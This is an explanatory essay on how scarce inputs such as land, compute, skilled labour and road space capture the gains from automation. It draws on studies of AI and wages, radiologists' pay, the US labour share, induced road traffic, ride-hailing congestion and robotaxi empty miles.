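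In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of 30 per cent or more by 2040 and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have affected them much. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and looking after a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and argues that the elasticity will then stop mattering because people will no longer be the weak links.

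That last step applies only to whether human labour limits growth. Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain, and the elasticity would still determine how much of total income goes to them. With faster automation, the scarce input would belong to people who own power plants and sites rather than people who sell their work.

Capital can receive a high share of income even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. In that model, the Baumol effect, by which spending shifts towards work whose productivity lags behind, lowers capital's share. But automation reaches new tasks quickly enough to raise the share by more than the Baumol effect lowers it, even when the tasks are complements.

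### When ordinary workers and ordinary capital both lose ground

If a third party owns the scarce input, technical progress can leave both workers and investors with a smaller share. From the mid-1980s, ordinary American workers received a falling share of income while real interest rates also fell. This is hard to explain with a model that has only labour and capital. In such a model, wages and returns on capital add up to total output if the economy is competitive. Better technology produces more output from the same inputs, so it cannot reduce both.

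Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, add a third input, also called B. Labour and capital together take the place of X, and digital technology makes them more abundant. Their combined share of income falls whenever the elasticity between them and B is below one. Wages and the return on capital fall outright only if the elasticity is below B's share of income, the same condition as for the total income of X. If B receives half of all income, for example, the elasticity must be below 0.5. This version of the rule assumes that labour and capital divide their joint income in constant proportions.

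No statistic records the income of B, the scarce input, so Benzell and colleagues estimate it for US companies outside finance by adding up income that seems to belong neither to ordinary workers nor to ordinary capital. They first count the pay of the top 3 per cent of earners. Tax records show that most wages cluster around a typical level, but the highest follow a power law, in which a few people earn many times more than the rest. About 3 per cent of workers have been in this group since 1980. The researchers then add the profit left after taxes, all wages and a normal return on buildings, equipment and other capital.

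By this measure, B's share rose from 6.7 per cent of the companies' value added in 1984 to 31.4 per cent in 2006. Roughly half the increase came from top pay and half from profit. The housing boom inflated the 2006 figure because business buildings gained 11 per cent in value in 2005, which reduced the calculated cost of holding capital and left more income to count as profit.

Benzell and colleagues find that an elasticity of 0.33 closely reproduces the decline in the income shares of ordinary labour and capital. But B's measured share never quite reached 33 per cent, so by their own rule, better technology would still have raised ordinary wages slightly. The return on capital falls in their simulation because capital accumulates over time. Their results are therefore better evidence for why ordinary workers and investors received a smaller share of income than for why pay might have fallen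 outright.

It is also unclear what B is. Benzell and colleagues suggest exceptional talent, know-how built into an organisation, or what they call virtual real estate, such as the position of a dominant social network. They find that chief executives earn more in industries and firms that rely more on information technology, even after accounting for the firm's market value. That fits the talent explanation, though it doesn't show that technology caused the higher pay. They acknowledge that income from an unobserved input looks exactly like a markup from market power. The distinction matters for policy because more competition would reduce monopoly profits but would not create more exceptional managers.

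### When cheaper automation lowers the rent

In all these models the bottleneck is something firms need for production. In Song's model of land and automated goods, households buy the fixed good for its own sake. Its total rent is:

Rent = (b/g)(M − qX)

Here X is the amount of the automated good that households buy, q is its price and M is the economy's stock of general resources. People give weight b to the fixed good and weight g to everything else. Making the automated good uses up qX of the general resources, and people consume the rest directly. In this model people always spend b/g times as much on the fixed good as on that direct consumption, so the rent rises only when qX falls.

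Suppose M is 100 and b equals g. At a price of 1, people buy 40 units of the automated good, so the rent is 60. The price then falls to 0.10. If people now buy 100 units, they spend 10 and the rent rises to 90. If they buy 400, they still spend 40 and the rent stays at 60. If they buy 700, they spend 70 and the rent falls to 30. The price is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the price of automation alone whether landowners gain.

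The outcome depends on how quickly people's desire for the automated good fades as they get more of it. If consuming 1 per cent more reduces the value of an additional unit by more than 1 per cent, spending on the good falls and the rent rises. If that value falls by less than 1 per cent, the rent falls. In the example with X and B, the bottleneck's income rose even with an elasticity of 2, because the extra X used up nothing else. In Song's model, producing more of the automated good uses resources that people could otherwise have bid for land.

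The same reasoning explains how a fixed stock of compute can lose its rent. When compute is one of several inputs and demand for the output is fixed, better technology reduces the amount of the other inputs needed. Compute earns a constant 35 cents for every 65 cents spent on those inputs, so its rent falls as that spending falls. In the simulation, the rent drops from 64 to almost zero.

If the machines instead set a hard limit on output, and technology cannot raise that limit indefinitely, the price stays above cost, as it did at the full dock. The simulated rent then rises from 446 to 607. All of Song's figures come from simulations with invented inputs, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure what real chips earn. An empirical test would have to establish whether better software frees up capacity or new demand fills it again.

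### Why it matters who owns both money and land

Song also works out who gets to use the fixed good once demand for the automated good has settled. When b equals g, each person's share of its use is the average of their share of its ownership and their share of purchasing power, excluding income from the fixed good. In a two-person economy, someone with 80 per cent of the purchasing power and 80 per cent of the land gets to use 80 per cent of the land. Dividing ownership of the land equally would reduce this to 65 per cent.

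But suppose one person has 80 per cent of the purchasing power and the other owns 80 per cent of the land. Their advantages cancel out, and each uses half the land. Dividing ownership equally would give the person with more purchasing power the use of 65 per cent, so the reform makes access less equal. In a simulation with 200 people, the same reform halves inequality of access when the people with more purchasing power also own more land, but creates inequality when the two advantages exactly offset each other. A public that wants to divide a bottleneck more fairly would need to know who owns the scarce asset and what else those people own.

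In this model, owning compute affects access to land only while compute earns a rent. Under the hard limit on throughput, each extra percentage point of compute ownership gives the owner roughly 0.3 points more of the fixed good. Song cautions that the model covers only the income from ownership. Owners may also be able to exclude others, obtain data or influence politics, even if the asset earns no rent.

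## When human work is the bottleneck

Most people own little land and no data centres, so they gain from a bottleneck mainly when the scarce input is their own work. This usually happened in Jones and Tonetti's account of American growth, where cheaper machines raised the income of people who did work that machines could not. Whether AI has the same effect depends on what else is scarce and whether AI can finish a job without a person.

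*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) separates three cases, using a model that builds on *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023). In the model, work consists of problems, and each solved problem is worth 1. People differ in the share of problems they can solve. Anyone who gets stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but helping takes time, so firms give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep experts for the exceptions. AI turns each unit of compute into an agent with a fixed level of knowledge. The remaining input is the opportunity, a piece of work that somebody will pay for.

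### Compute, opportunities or people

Suppose an AI agent can solve 80 per cent of problems, and answering a request for help takes half as long as attempting a problem.

If there are more opportunities than people and agents can take on, opportunities have no price. Some agents work alone, so the rent for an agent is 0.80, the amount it produces by itself. A person who can solve 20 per cent of problems needs help with the other 80 per cent, which takes 0.4 of an agent's time. Together they solve 80 per cent of all problems, and the person keeps 0.48 after paying 0.32 for the help. Someone who can solve only 10 per cent needs more help and keeps 0.44. The difference of 0.04 is the value of the compute that the more knowledgeable person saves.

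An expert who can solve 95 per cent of problems earns more by helping agents than by working alone. Agents get stuck on one problem in five, so the expert has time to support ten of them. With that help, each agent solves 95 per cent of its problems instead of 80, and the expert earns the difference, 10 × 0.15 = 1.50.

If compute outgrows the supply of opportunities and AI can work without a person, some agents go unused and their rent falls to zero. Whoever owns an opportunity can then put an agent to work on it without paying rent and collect 0.80. People who know less than the AI lose their jobs. Experts still handle the exceptions, but fewer people count as experts as AI improves.

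The outcome reverses if compute is plentiful but every job needs a person for judgement, accountability or some physical act. All income goes to workers, and compute and opportunities earn nothing. Free AI advice lets anyone who relies on it perform at the AI's level, so the person who can solve 20 per cent of problems now earns 0.80. Experts lose their advantage because there are no independent agents to supervise and AI competes with them as an adviser.

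The table applies the model's wage formulas to a population in which every level of knowledge is equally common.

| | Before AI | Compute scarce | Compute plentiful, AI works alone | Compute plentiful, every job needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | – | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Person who can solve 20% | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Person who can solve 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.88 |
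| Person who can solve 95% | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.97 |

The person who knows exactly as much as the AI loses in every case, and loses most when AI can work alone. The least knowledgeable people gain slightly when compute is scarce, but only because this AI is fairly good. Ide and Talamàs show that a weaker AI would compete with them for routine work and draw the best experts away from helping them. They also show that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a rule that requires a person in every job raises the pay of the least knowledgeable but lowers total output.

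This distinction may explain why studies of AI at work seem to conflict. Experiments that found the largest gains among the least experienced workers mostly tested assistants that advise a person. But after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones, as the model predicts if firms treat AI as a junior colleague. Interest rates were also rising then, so the timing alone does not show that AI was the cause.

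### When new opportunities keep compute scarce

Garicano argues that owners of opportunities will not keep the gains for long if other people can create more opportunities. Suppose creating one costs 0.30, less than the 0.80 an agent can earn from it. Entrepreneurs then create more until compute is scarce again and an agent rents for 0.50. An opportunity sells for 0.30, which only covers the cost of creating it, and people once more earn a wage by saving compute. If creating an opportunity costs 0.90, nobody does it, and owners of existing opportunities keep the full 0.80.

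Most of the cost of an opportunity comes from turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt. Someone has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. In this model, clearer liability rules or cheaper checking would therefore help workers, even if these changes also made AI easier to use.

The argument assumes that anyone can create an opportunity at a constant cost. This assumption is reasonable for tutoring or software, but not for shipments through a full dock or houses that need a building permit. When each new job needs a place and nature or law limits how many places there are, entrepreneurs cannot compete away the owner's income.

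### When workers concentrate on what is left

Garicano's model treats a job as one kind of problem, but most jobs combine several tasks. In a 2026 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study what happens when AI takes over only some of those tasks. O-ring models are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. They multiply the quality of each task together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the others.

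Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who spends half the day on each produces 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine takes over one task and matches the worker's quality of 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and raise its quality to 1, which doubles output to 0.5. A machine with a quality below 0.25 would reduce output, so it would not be worth using even if it were free.

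If nobody else can do the remaining task, the worker may collect much of the gain from automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate displacement when its tasks depend on one another, because these measures usually average the risk to each task separately. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes what they gain from automating the next.

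But higher output per worker does not guarantee higher pay. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of lawyers who no longer have to review routine documents. These lawyers can spend their days on strategy if cheaper and better advice attracts enough new clients. Otherwise, firms need fewer of them. Pay also depends on which tasks disappear. When software takes over routine bookkeeping, the remaining exceptions require more expertise, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the most difficult task, more people can do the job, and wages can fall even as employment grows. A firm that can credibly threaten to automate the whole job may no longer have to share the gain with its workers.

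### When AI can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens if no essential task permanently needs a person. He assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to use a finite amount of compute to do each kind of valuable work. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or doing science, must expand or become ever more valuable for growth to continue indefinitely. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

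In this model, people cannot remain the only ones doing bottleneck work. If the supply of human labor stayed fixed while everything else grew, the value of that work would rise until it was worth automating, however much compute that took. From then on, a worker's labor would be worth as much as the compute needed to replace it.

Suppose replacing a worker takes 10 units of compute and each unit adds 2 to output. The wage is then 20, and 100 workers earn 2,000 in total. If the economy also has 1,000 units of compute, these earn another 2,000, and labour's share of income is half. If compute grows to 99,000 units, the workers still earn 2,000, but that is now 1 per cent of total income. As compute keeps growing, labour's share tends to zero, while the wage stays at 20.

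Wages for supplementary work can't rise above this ceiling either, because a higher wage would make that work worth automating too. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* also ends in full automation when tasks are complements, but data drives the automation rather than compute.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as in an economy without AI. If they earned less, a representative group of them could withdraw and produce as people did before AI, and total output would rise. That is impossible in a competitive economy that already produces as much as it can. The argument fails if the group also needs land or energy that AI firms are bidding for. Restrepo acknowledges this and shows only that the combined income from work and those other inputs would rise, so landowners could gain while workers lost.

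In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the gain to workers for another reason. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose in the move from here to full automation. Thompson and his coauthors also point out that minerals or other materials could still limit growth, and that compute cannot replace an athlete if spectators pay to watch a human struggle.

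They also doubt that compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018, although chips for parallel computing kept improving for longer. One of their reasons for expecting a delay has since weakened. They cite a best AI score of 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, compared with 62 per cent for people. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The argument about cost is more durable, because a firm will not automate a task that a person does more cheaply.

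How workers fare during the transition depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects people to move gradually out of the tasks that AI takes over, with total wages rising throughout. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, the few people who can do it may earn a large premium. That premium disappears suddenly when someone learns how to automate the task, so high pay doesn't show that an occupation is safe from automation.

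Workers as a whole can do badly even when the remaining jobs pay well. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a case in which total labour income collapses because jobs disappear, while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises.

### How workers lose rents they already have

Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere even though their skills are not scarce. Union contracts, licensing rules and bargaining can raise pay this way, as can employers who pay extra to keep workers motivated. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms have the strongest reason to automate these jobs.

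Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one pays 20 an hour and the other pays 27 because of a union contract. A machine can do the better-paid job for 24 an hour. The employer saves 3 by using it, and the worker, who moves to the other job, loses 7. The remaining 4 is lost to everyone, because the machine costs 24 and frees a worker whose time is worth only 20 elsewhere. If both jobs had paid 20, no employer would have bought the machine.

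Acemoglu and Restrepo measure such losses in the United States between 1980 and 2016 by dividing workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. They use each group's routine jobs in 49 industries and the spread of robots, software and specialised machinery to estimate what share of the group's tasks firms automated. Average wages in groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks fell by about 20 per cent relative to others.

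Within the exposed groups, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles and less at the bottom. Automation would produce this pattern if it removed jobs that pay a premium, because the lowest-paid members of a group have no premium to lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the lost jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than workers' alternatives, and that losing this premium explains a fifth of the relative fall in wages. Their estimate of the premium drops to 28 per cent after they adjust for unpleasant working conditions, which also raise pay. A second method, which tracks people's movement out of industries and occupations that pay unusually well, gives similar results.

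The cost to the economy is larger than these figures suggest. Automation saved enough on production costs to raise productivity by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. The calculation assumes that only routine tasks were automated, so it may not apply to AI that can do expert work. It also assumes that the wage premium was a rent. If some of the premium paid for skills that the data do not record, less of the gain was lost.

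### Radiologists' pay

Garicano uses radiology as an example of work where AI is plentiful but every job still needs a person. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, advised people to stop training as radiologists because he thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. But hospitals deal with more variation than a benchmark contains, and someone must be liable for mistakes, so they have kept a radiologist in charge.

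American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. The figure comes from a survey of only about 177 radiologists, but a separate survey also suggests that their pay is rising quickly. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that radiology was the only specialty to rank among the ten with the fastest pay growth in both 2024 and 2025. It was also the seventh most recruited.

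It is less clear that AI caused the increase. AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* reports that physicians' pay as a whole rose by about 3 per cent, so radiologists did unusually well. But in the survey that put radiologists' raise at 9 per cent, emergency physicians, anaesthetists and orthopaedic specialists all gained 8 per cent, and nobody had predicted that AI would replace them by now. Strong demand for scans and a limited supply of doctors could explain most of the rise. The evidence shows only that AI has not yet reduced radiologists' pay.

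The shortage extends to people who do the physical part of the work. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Reading scans faster does not help a patient who is waiting for someone to operate the scanner.

Radiologists could lose their position as a bottleneck if hospitals let AI read some scans alone. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg says this could sharply change pay in breast imaging, where most doctors are now paid by how much work they do. A scan that AI reads alone would no longer count towards a doctor's total.

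### Builders and the labour share

Data centres have increased demand for construction, another kind of work that AI cannot yet do. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Chicago manager, quoted by the Federal Reserve, who said the industry would be in recession without data-centre projects. How much this demand raises pay for electricians and other builders depends on how quickly workers can move from other construction or train for the trade. If many can do so quickly, the gain to each will be small and brief.

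Labour's share of the whole economy has fallen despite gains in a few occupations. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total of wages, profits and other income. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Roytburg gives 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, the lowest since 1947, but uses a different measure, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

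Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes them to a decade of older automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and investment in equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data support the view that automation's role goes back well before AI, with robots, software and specialised machinery accounting for about half of the differences between industries in how labour's share changed after 1987.

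In the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 1.7 per cent while hours worked rose by only 0.3 per cent. Pay barely kept up with prices, and profit margins reached a record 14.9 per cent of GDP. Restrepo's model predicts a falling labour share, but any increase in profit margins would also lower that share, with or without AI. In the 1990s, large firms also took the first gains from new technology, and wages rose later, once cheaper software had spread through the economy. Roytburg cautions that AI may not follow the same timetable, and Daco thinks labour's share could fall below 50 per cent.

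## What happens when driving becomes easier: induced demand on roads

A radiologist whose work is scarce can charge more for it. But most roads are free to enter however crowded they get, so drivers lose time instead of paying more, and nobody earns an income from the scarce road space. When driving becomes easier, people drive more. Economists call the extra traffic induced demand, meaning use that appears because something has become cheaper or faster.

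Driving can become easier because a government adds lanes, or because a technology makes each trip cheaper or less tiring while the number of lanes stays the same. Only the second case resembles AI automation around a fixed bottleneck, since adding lanes widens the bottleneck.

On an imaginary road, each trip costs the driver 10 in fuel and effort, plus 1 in delay for every 100 trips an hour. People want to make 50 × (40 − full cost) trips an hour, where the full cost includes delay. At 1,000 trips an hour, delay adds 10, so the full cost is 20, and at that cost people want to make exactly 1,000 trips. Doubling the road's capacity halves the delay at any given level of traffic. A driverless car instead cuts the cost of fuel and effort from 10 to 4, mostly because the passenger can work or sleep.

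| | At the start | Road doubled | Driving made cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and effort per trip | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Delay per trip | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Full cost per trip | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Trips an hour | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Travellers' gain an hour | – | 4,400 | 4,400 |

Both changes add 200 trips an hour and make travellers equally better off, but delay decreases on the wider road and increases on the fixed one. Cheaper driving saves 6 a trip, and delay from the extra traffic offsets 2 of that. If the number of trips had stayed at 1,000, travellers would have gained 6,000. Congestion reduces that gain by 1,600, to 4,400. At the full dock with free access, waiting used up the whole gain. A road loses less because it has no fixed number of places, so more cars can enter, although each one slows the rest.

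### What new lanes do to traffic

The effect of new lanes on traffic is hard to measure because governments don't build roads at random. If they build where they expect traffic to grow, the lanes will seem to cause traffic that was coming anyway, and if they build to help declining regions, the effect will look too small.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, avoid this problem by using old maps. They study 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, and use explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, the railways of 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate network to predict how much interstate highway each area has. Modern highways often follow these lines, but the explorers did not choose their routes based on modern traffic. Statisticians call such a predictor an instrument. It works only if it affects traffic through its effect on roads, so Duranton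 and Turner also adjust for each area's population and geography.

The preferred estimate is an elasticity of 1.03. When an area's interstate lanes grew by 10 per cent, driving on them grew by about 10.3 per cent, leaving each lane about as busy as before. A simple comparison between areas gives 0.86, and a comparison of changes over time gives 1.00. The three instruments give somewhat different estimates, with 0.75 from the explorers' routes alone and 1.10 from the 1947 plan alone. The evidence for other major city roads is weaker because the old maps do not predict where those roads are.

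New lanes nevertheless caused only a small part of the growth in traffic between 1983 and 2003. Over that period, interstate lane length in the average area rose by about 12 per cent, while traffic rose by 105 per cent. With an elasticity of about one, the new lanes account for roughly 12 percentage points of that increase. The rest came from growing demand for existing lanes.

If new road space attracts drivers, the space freed when some drivers switch to the bus should attract others too. Consistent with this, Duranton and Turner find no evidence that areas with more buses had less traffic.

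Estimates for Japan and Europe are similar. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, cite an elasticity of 1.24 from Hsu and Zhang's 2014 study of Japanese urban areas. Their own estimate for 545 European urban areas between 1985 and 2005, using Roman roads as the instrument, is 1.2. The margin of error includes 0.7, at which traffic would grow more slowly than road space. Unlike Duranton and Turner, they find that expanding public transport reduces congestion.

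Tolls make a large difference in the European data. When lane length grows by 10 per cent, traffic rises by about 19 per cent in areas without toll highways, but by only about 3 per cent in areas where every highway has a toll. Garcia-López and colleagues urge caution, because governments may have put tolls on the busiest routes, and only 77 of the areas had tolls on all their highways. Most of these tolls were meant to pay for construction, so the data do not directly test charges meant to reduce crowding.

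### Why a road that is no faster can still be worth widening

All these estimates measure distance driven, and none of the data sets includes speed. Manville (2024), in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*, accepts an elasticity of one as the best estimate for ordinary free lanes, but warns that distance is an imperfect measure of congestion. A jammed lane carries fewer vehicles an hour than a flowing one, so traffic per lane can rise while delay falls.

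*“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory* (2024) objects to inferring congestion from the distance people drive. The paper defines congestion as delay and proves, in several theoretical models, that extra road capacity reduces delay even after people travel more and the city's population grows. The same is true of the imaginary road. People make the 200 extra trips only because the full cost of a trip has fallen, so those trips cannot push it all the way back up.

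Measured speeds give this argument limited support. In the studies Manville reviews, traffic in urban California sped up after roadworks but returned to its old speed within about a year, and a highway expansion in England had a similar result. Traffic on widened highways between Dutch cities stayed faster for six years, but the benefit covered only about 40 per cent of the cost.

However, speed doesn't measure the whole benefit of a wider road. Suppose 3,000 people want to reach work at eight, and a congested road carries 1,000 of them every half hour. The rush lasts 90 minutes. If a wider road carries 1,500 every half hour at the same slow speed, the rush lasts an hour and more people arrive close to the time they want. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1962 that drivers would move to an expanded road from other times, other routes and other forms of transport until it was as slow as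 before. Some of those who moved are better off, even though cars at eight o'clock go no faster.

Extra driving can also benefit the people who do it. Manville gives the example of someone on a low income who buys a first car and can now reach a job. If every additional mile were only harmful, he points out, a new lane blocked by boulders would be better than one open to traffic.

But if traffic grows as much as Duranton and Turner found, travellers may keep little of the gain. Doubling the imaginary road increased trips by only 20 per cent. For trips to double, people would have to be willing to make almost any number of them at a full cost of 20. Delay would then return to 10 and travellers would gain nothing, since each new trip would be worth only what it cost. Duranton and Turner similarly conclude that demand must be nearly flat if the cost of driving stays the same when roads and traffic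 grow together. Any large benefit from new lanes would then have to go to people other than the drivers.

### New trips, freight and land

Duranton and Turner estimate where the additional interstate traffic comes from when an area extends its network by 10 per cent.

| Source | Share of the extra traffic |
|---|---|
| Households driving more | 9–39% |
| Trucks | 19–29% |
| New residents | 5–21% |
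| Traffic from other roads | 0–10% |

The ranges are wide. The low figures add up to only a third of the extra traffic, and the high ones to almost all of it. Even so, the figures show that little of the extra traffic simply moved from other roads.

Extending roads increases truck traffic by a larger percentage than car traffic. A 10 per cent extension increases truck traffic by 10 to 20 per cent in most estimates, and by 23 per cent in the preferred one. Areas with more interstate lanes also have more people working in trucking and warehousing. Competition makes haulage firms pass on most of what they save from quicker or more direct routes, so some of the value of a free road may reach shoppers who never use it.

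Landowners can also capture some of the gains, because better roads attract new residents. In earlier work, Duranton and Turner found that a 10 per cent larger road network increased an area's population by about 2 per cent over 20 years. Whether the newcomers benefit depends on housing. Suppose a new highway saves each commuter from an outlying village 5 a day, or 1,250 over 250 working days. If nobody can build more houses there and plenty of people want to move in, they will bid the yearly rent up by 1,250, which cancels the tenants' saving on travel. For an investor who wants a 5 per cent return, the extra rent adds 25,000 to the value of a house.

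If builders can add houses at a constant cost, rents do not rise and residents keep the saving, at least until their own cars slow the road. If traffic reduces the saving to 2 a day, the largest possible gain to the owner of an existing house falls from 25,000 to 10,000. Landowners cannot capture the part of the saving that is lost to congestion. Researchers cannot tell from traffic counts how much is lost this way and how much goes to landowners. To measure the landowners' share, they need land prices or rents from before and after a road opens, and from similar places without a new road.

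Even when a bottleneck is free to use, the gain may therefore go to someone who owns a fixed asset nearby, rather than staying with users or being lost to waiting. Easier driving could have the same effect without any new road. If commuters can work or sleep on the way, they will pay more for distant houses than they do now, as long as traffic does not slow too much.

### Households with a chauffeur

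Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles*, imitated a driverless car by giving 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Most households had a chauffeur for one week, and nine had one for two weeks. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and could also run errands or collect people alone. Households still paid for fuel, parking and tolls, so only the driving itself became free. The researchers compared the households' travel in these weeks with their travel in weeks without a chauffeur.

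Total vehicle miles rose by 60 per cent. The chauffeur was alone in the car for nearly half of the additional miles. Household members made just 4 per cent more trips themselves, but their average trip was 17 per cent longer, and public transport's share of their travel fell by 70 per cent. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, an earlier pilot with 13 participants in the San Francisco Bay Area, found that the chauffeured car covered 82 per cent more miles, compared with 114 per cent more in Sacramento.

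Most of the empty miles came from cars returning home or going to pick someone up. Some households sent the car home to avoid paying for parking. This saved them money because road space, though also scarce, was free, but the empty cars took up room that other drivers wanted.

Some people benefited greatly. Households with retired members increased their mileage by 121 per cent, and older and disabled participants said they could travel at night or visit places that had been too far away. Treating all the additional driving as waste would overlook these benefits.

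The sample was small and unusual. The researchers invited 862 households, and 88 per cent of the final participants had a university degree, compared with 29 per cent of people in the region. Over a week or two, novelty could also raise mileage, and nobody would have time to move house. More fundamentally, 43 cars are too few to slow a region's traffic. On the imaginary road, a few travellers with driverless cars would face a full cost of 14, with delay still at 10. If everyone responded to that cost, they would want to make 1,300 trips, but the added congestion would reduce the number to 1,200. Harb and colleagues measure the response before congestion reacts, so the same technology in every household would probably increase mileage by less than 60 per cent.

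### Ride-hailing in San Francisco

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft made it cheaper and easier to get a car with a driver across a whole city, so the effect on congestion is visible. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, compare weekday traffic in San Francisco in 2010, when hardly anyone used these services, with traffic in 2016. They collected the positions of available cars every five seconds for six weeks and inferred a trip whenever a car disappeared from the map and reappeared elsewhere. To account for changes in jobs, population and streets, they used a travel model without ride-hailing, fitted to 2010.

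Over the six years, hours lost to delay rose by 62 per cent and total vehicle miles by 13 per cent. According to the model, delay would have risen by 22 per cent and vehicle miles by 7 per cent without ride-hailing. Traffic in 2016 was therefore about 5 per cent higher than it would have been without ride-hailing, but delay was 33 per cent higher, a difference of 26,000 vehicle hours every weekday. That works out at five and a half minutes of delay, shared among the city's drivers, for each additional mile.

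Part of the reason is that delay grows faster than traffic. Transport planners often describe travel time on a road with this formula:

T = T₀ × (1 + α(V/C)^β)

Here T₀ is the travel time on an empty road, V is traffic, C is capacity, and α and β are constants estimated from data. If β is 4, 10 per cent more traffic increases each driver's delay by 46 per cent. This adds a few seconds on a nearly empty road but can add several minutes downtown.

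Stopping also takes up road space. Erhardt and colleagues estimate that each pick-up or drop-off disturbs the kerb lane of a major street for about 145 seconds, much longer than the minute or so a passenger needs to get in or out. Each ride-hailing vehicle on a street replaced only about 0.3 other vehicles, for a net addition of about 0.7. In surveys from several cities, between 43 and 61 per cent of ride-hailing trips either replaced walking, cycling or public transport, or would not otherwise have taken place.

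The main weakness of the study is that the scenario without ride-hailing comes from a model. Uber's representatives suggested that deliveries and tourism caused the extra delay. Erhardt and colleagues calculate that tourism could add at most 1 per cent to trips within the city, but they lack the data to rule out deliveries. They also show that congestion grew more than expected on the streets and at the times of day with the most ride-hailing, so any other cause would have to follow the same pattern. An earlier study by Li and colleagues found that congestion fell in US urban areas after Uber arrived, but it recorded only the year of arrival, not how many people used the service or where.

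Passengers chose these rides, so they presumably gained from them, but most of the delay fell on other people, who received nothing in return. In the imaginary example, the average driver benefits because driving becomes cheaper for everyone. In San Francisco, people who kept driving ordinary cars only had slower journeys.

### Robotaxis and their empty miles

A robotaxi also has no driver, so it can wait or reposition itself without using anyone's time. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses the figures that Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported to California's regulator between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars completed about 14 million trips and drove 86 million miles, about 54 per cent of them with a passenger on board. An average ride of 3.4 miles therefore involved 6.3 miles of driving.

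Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of driving the same route therefore adds nearly three miles of traffic, though the robotaxi does not need a parking space at the destination. A robotaxi that replaces an Uber changes traffic very little if, as an estimate cited by Abdelhalim suggests, more than 40 per cent of ride-hailing miles are also empty. Erhardt and colleagues, however, give only 20 per cent for San Francisco.

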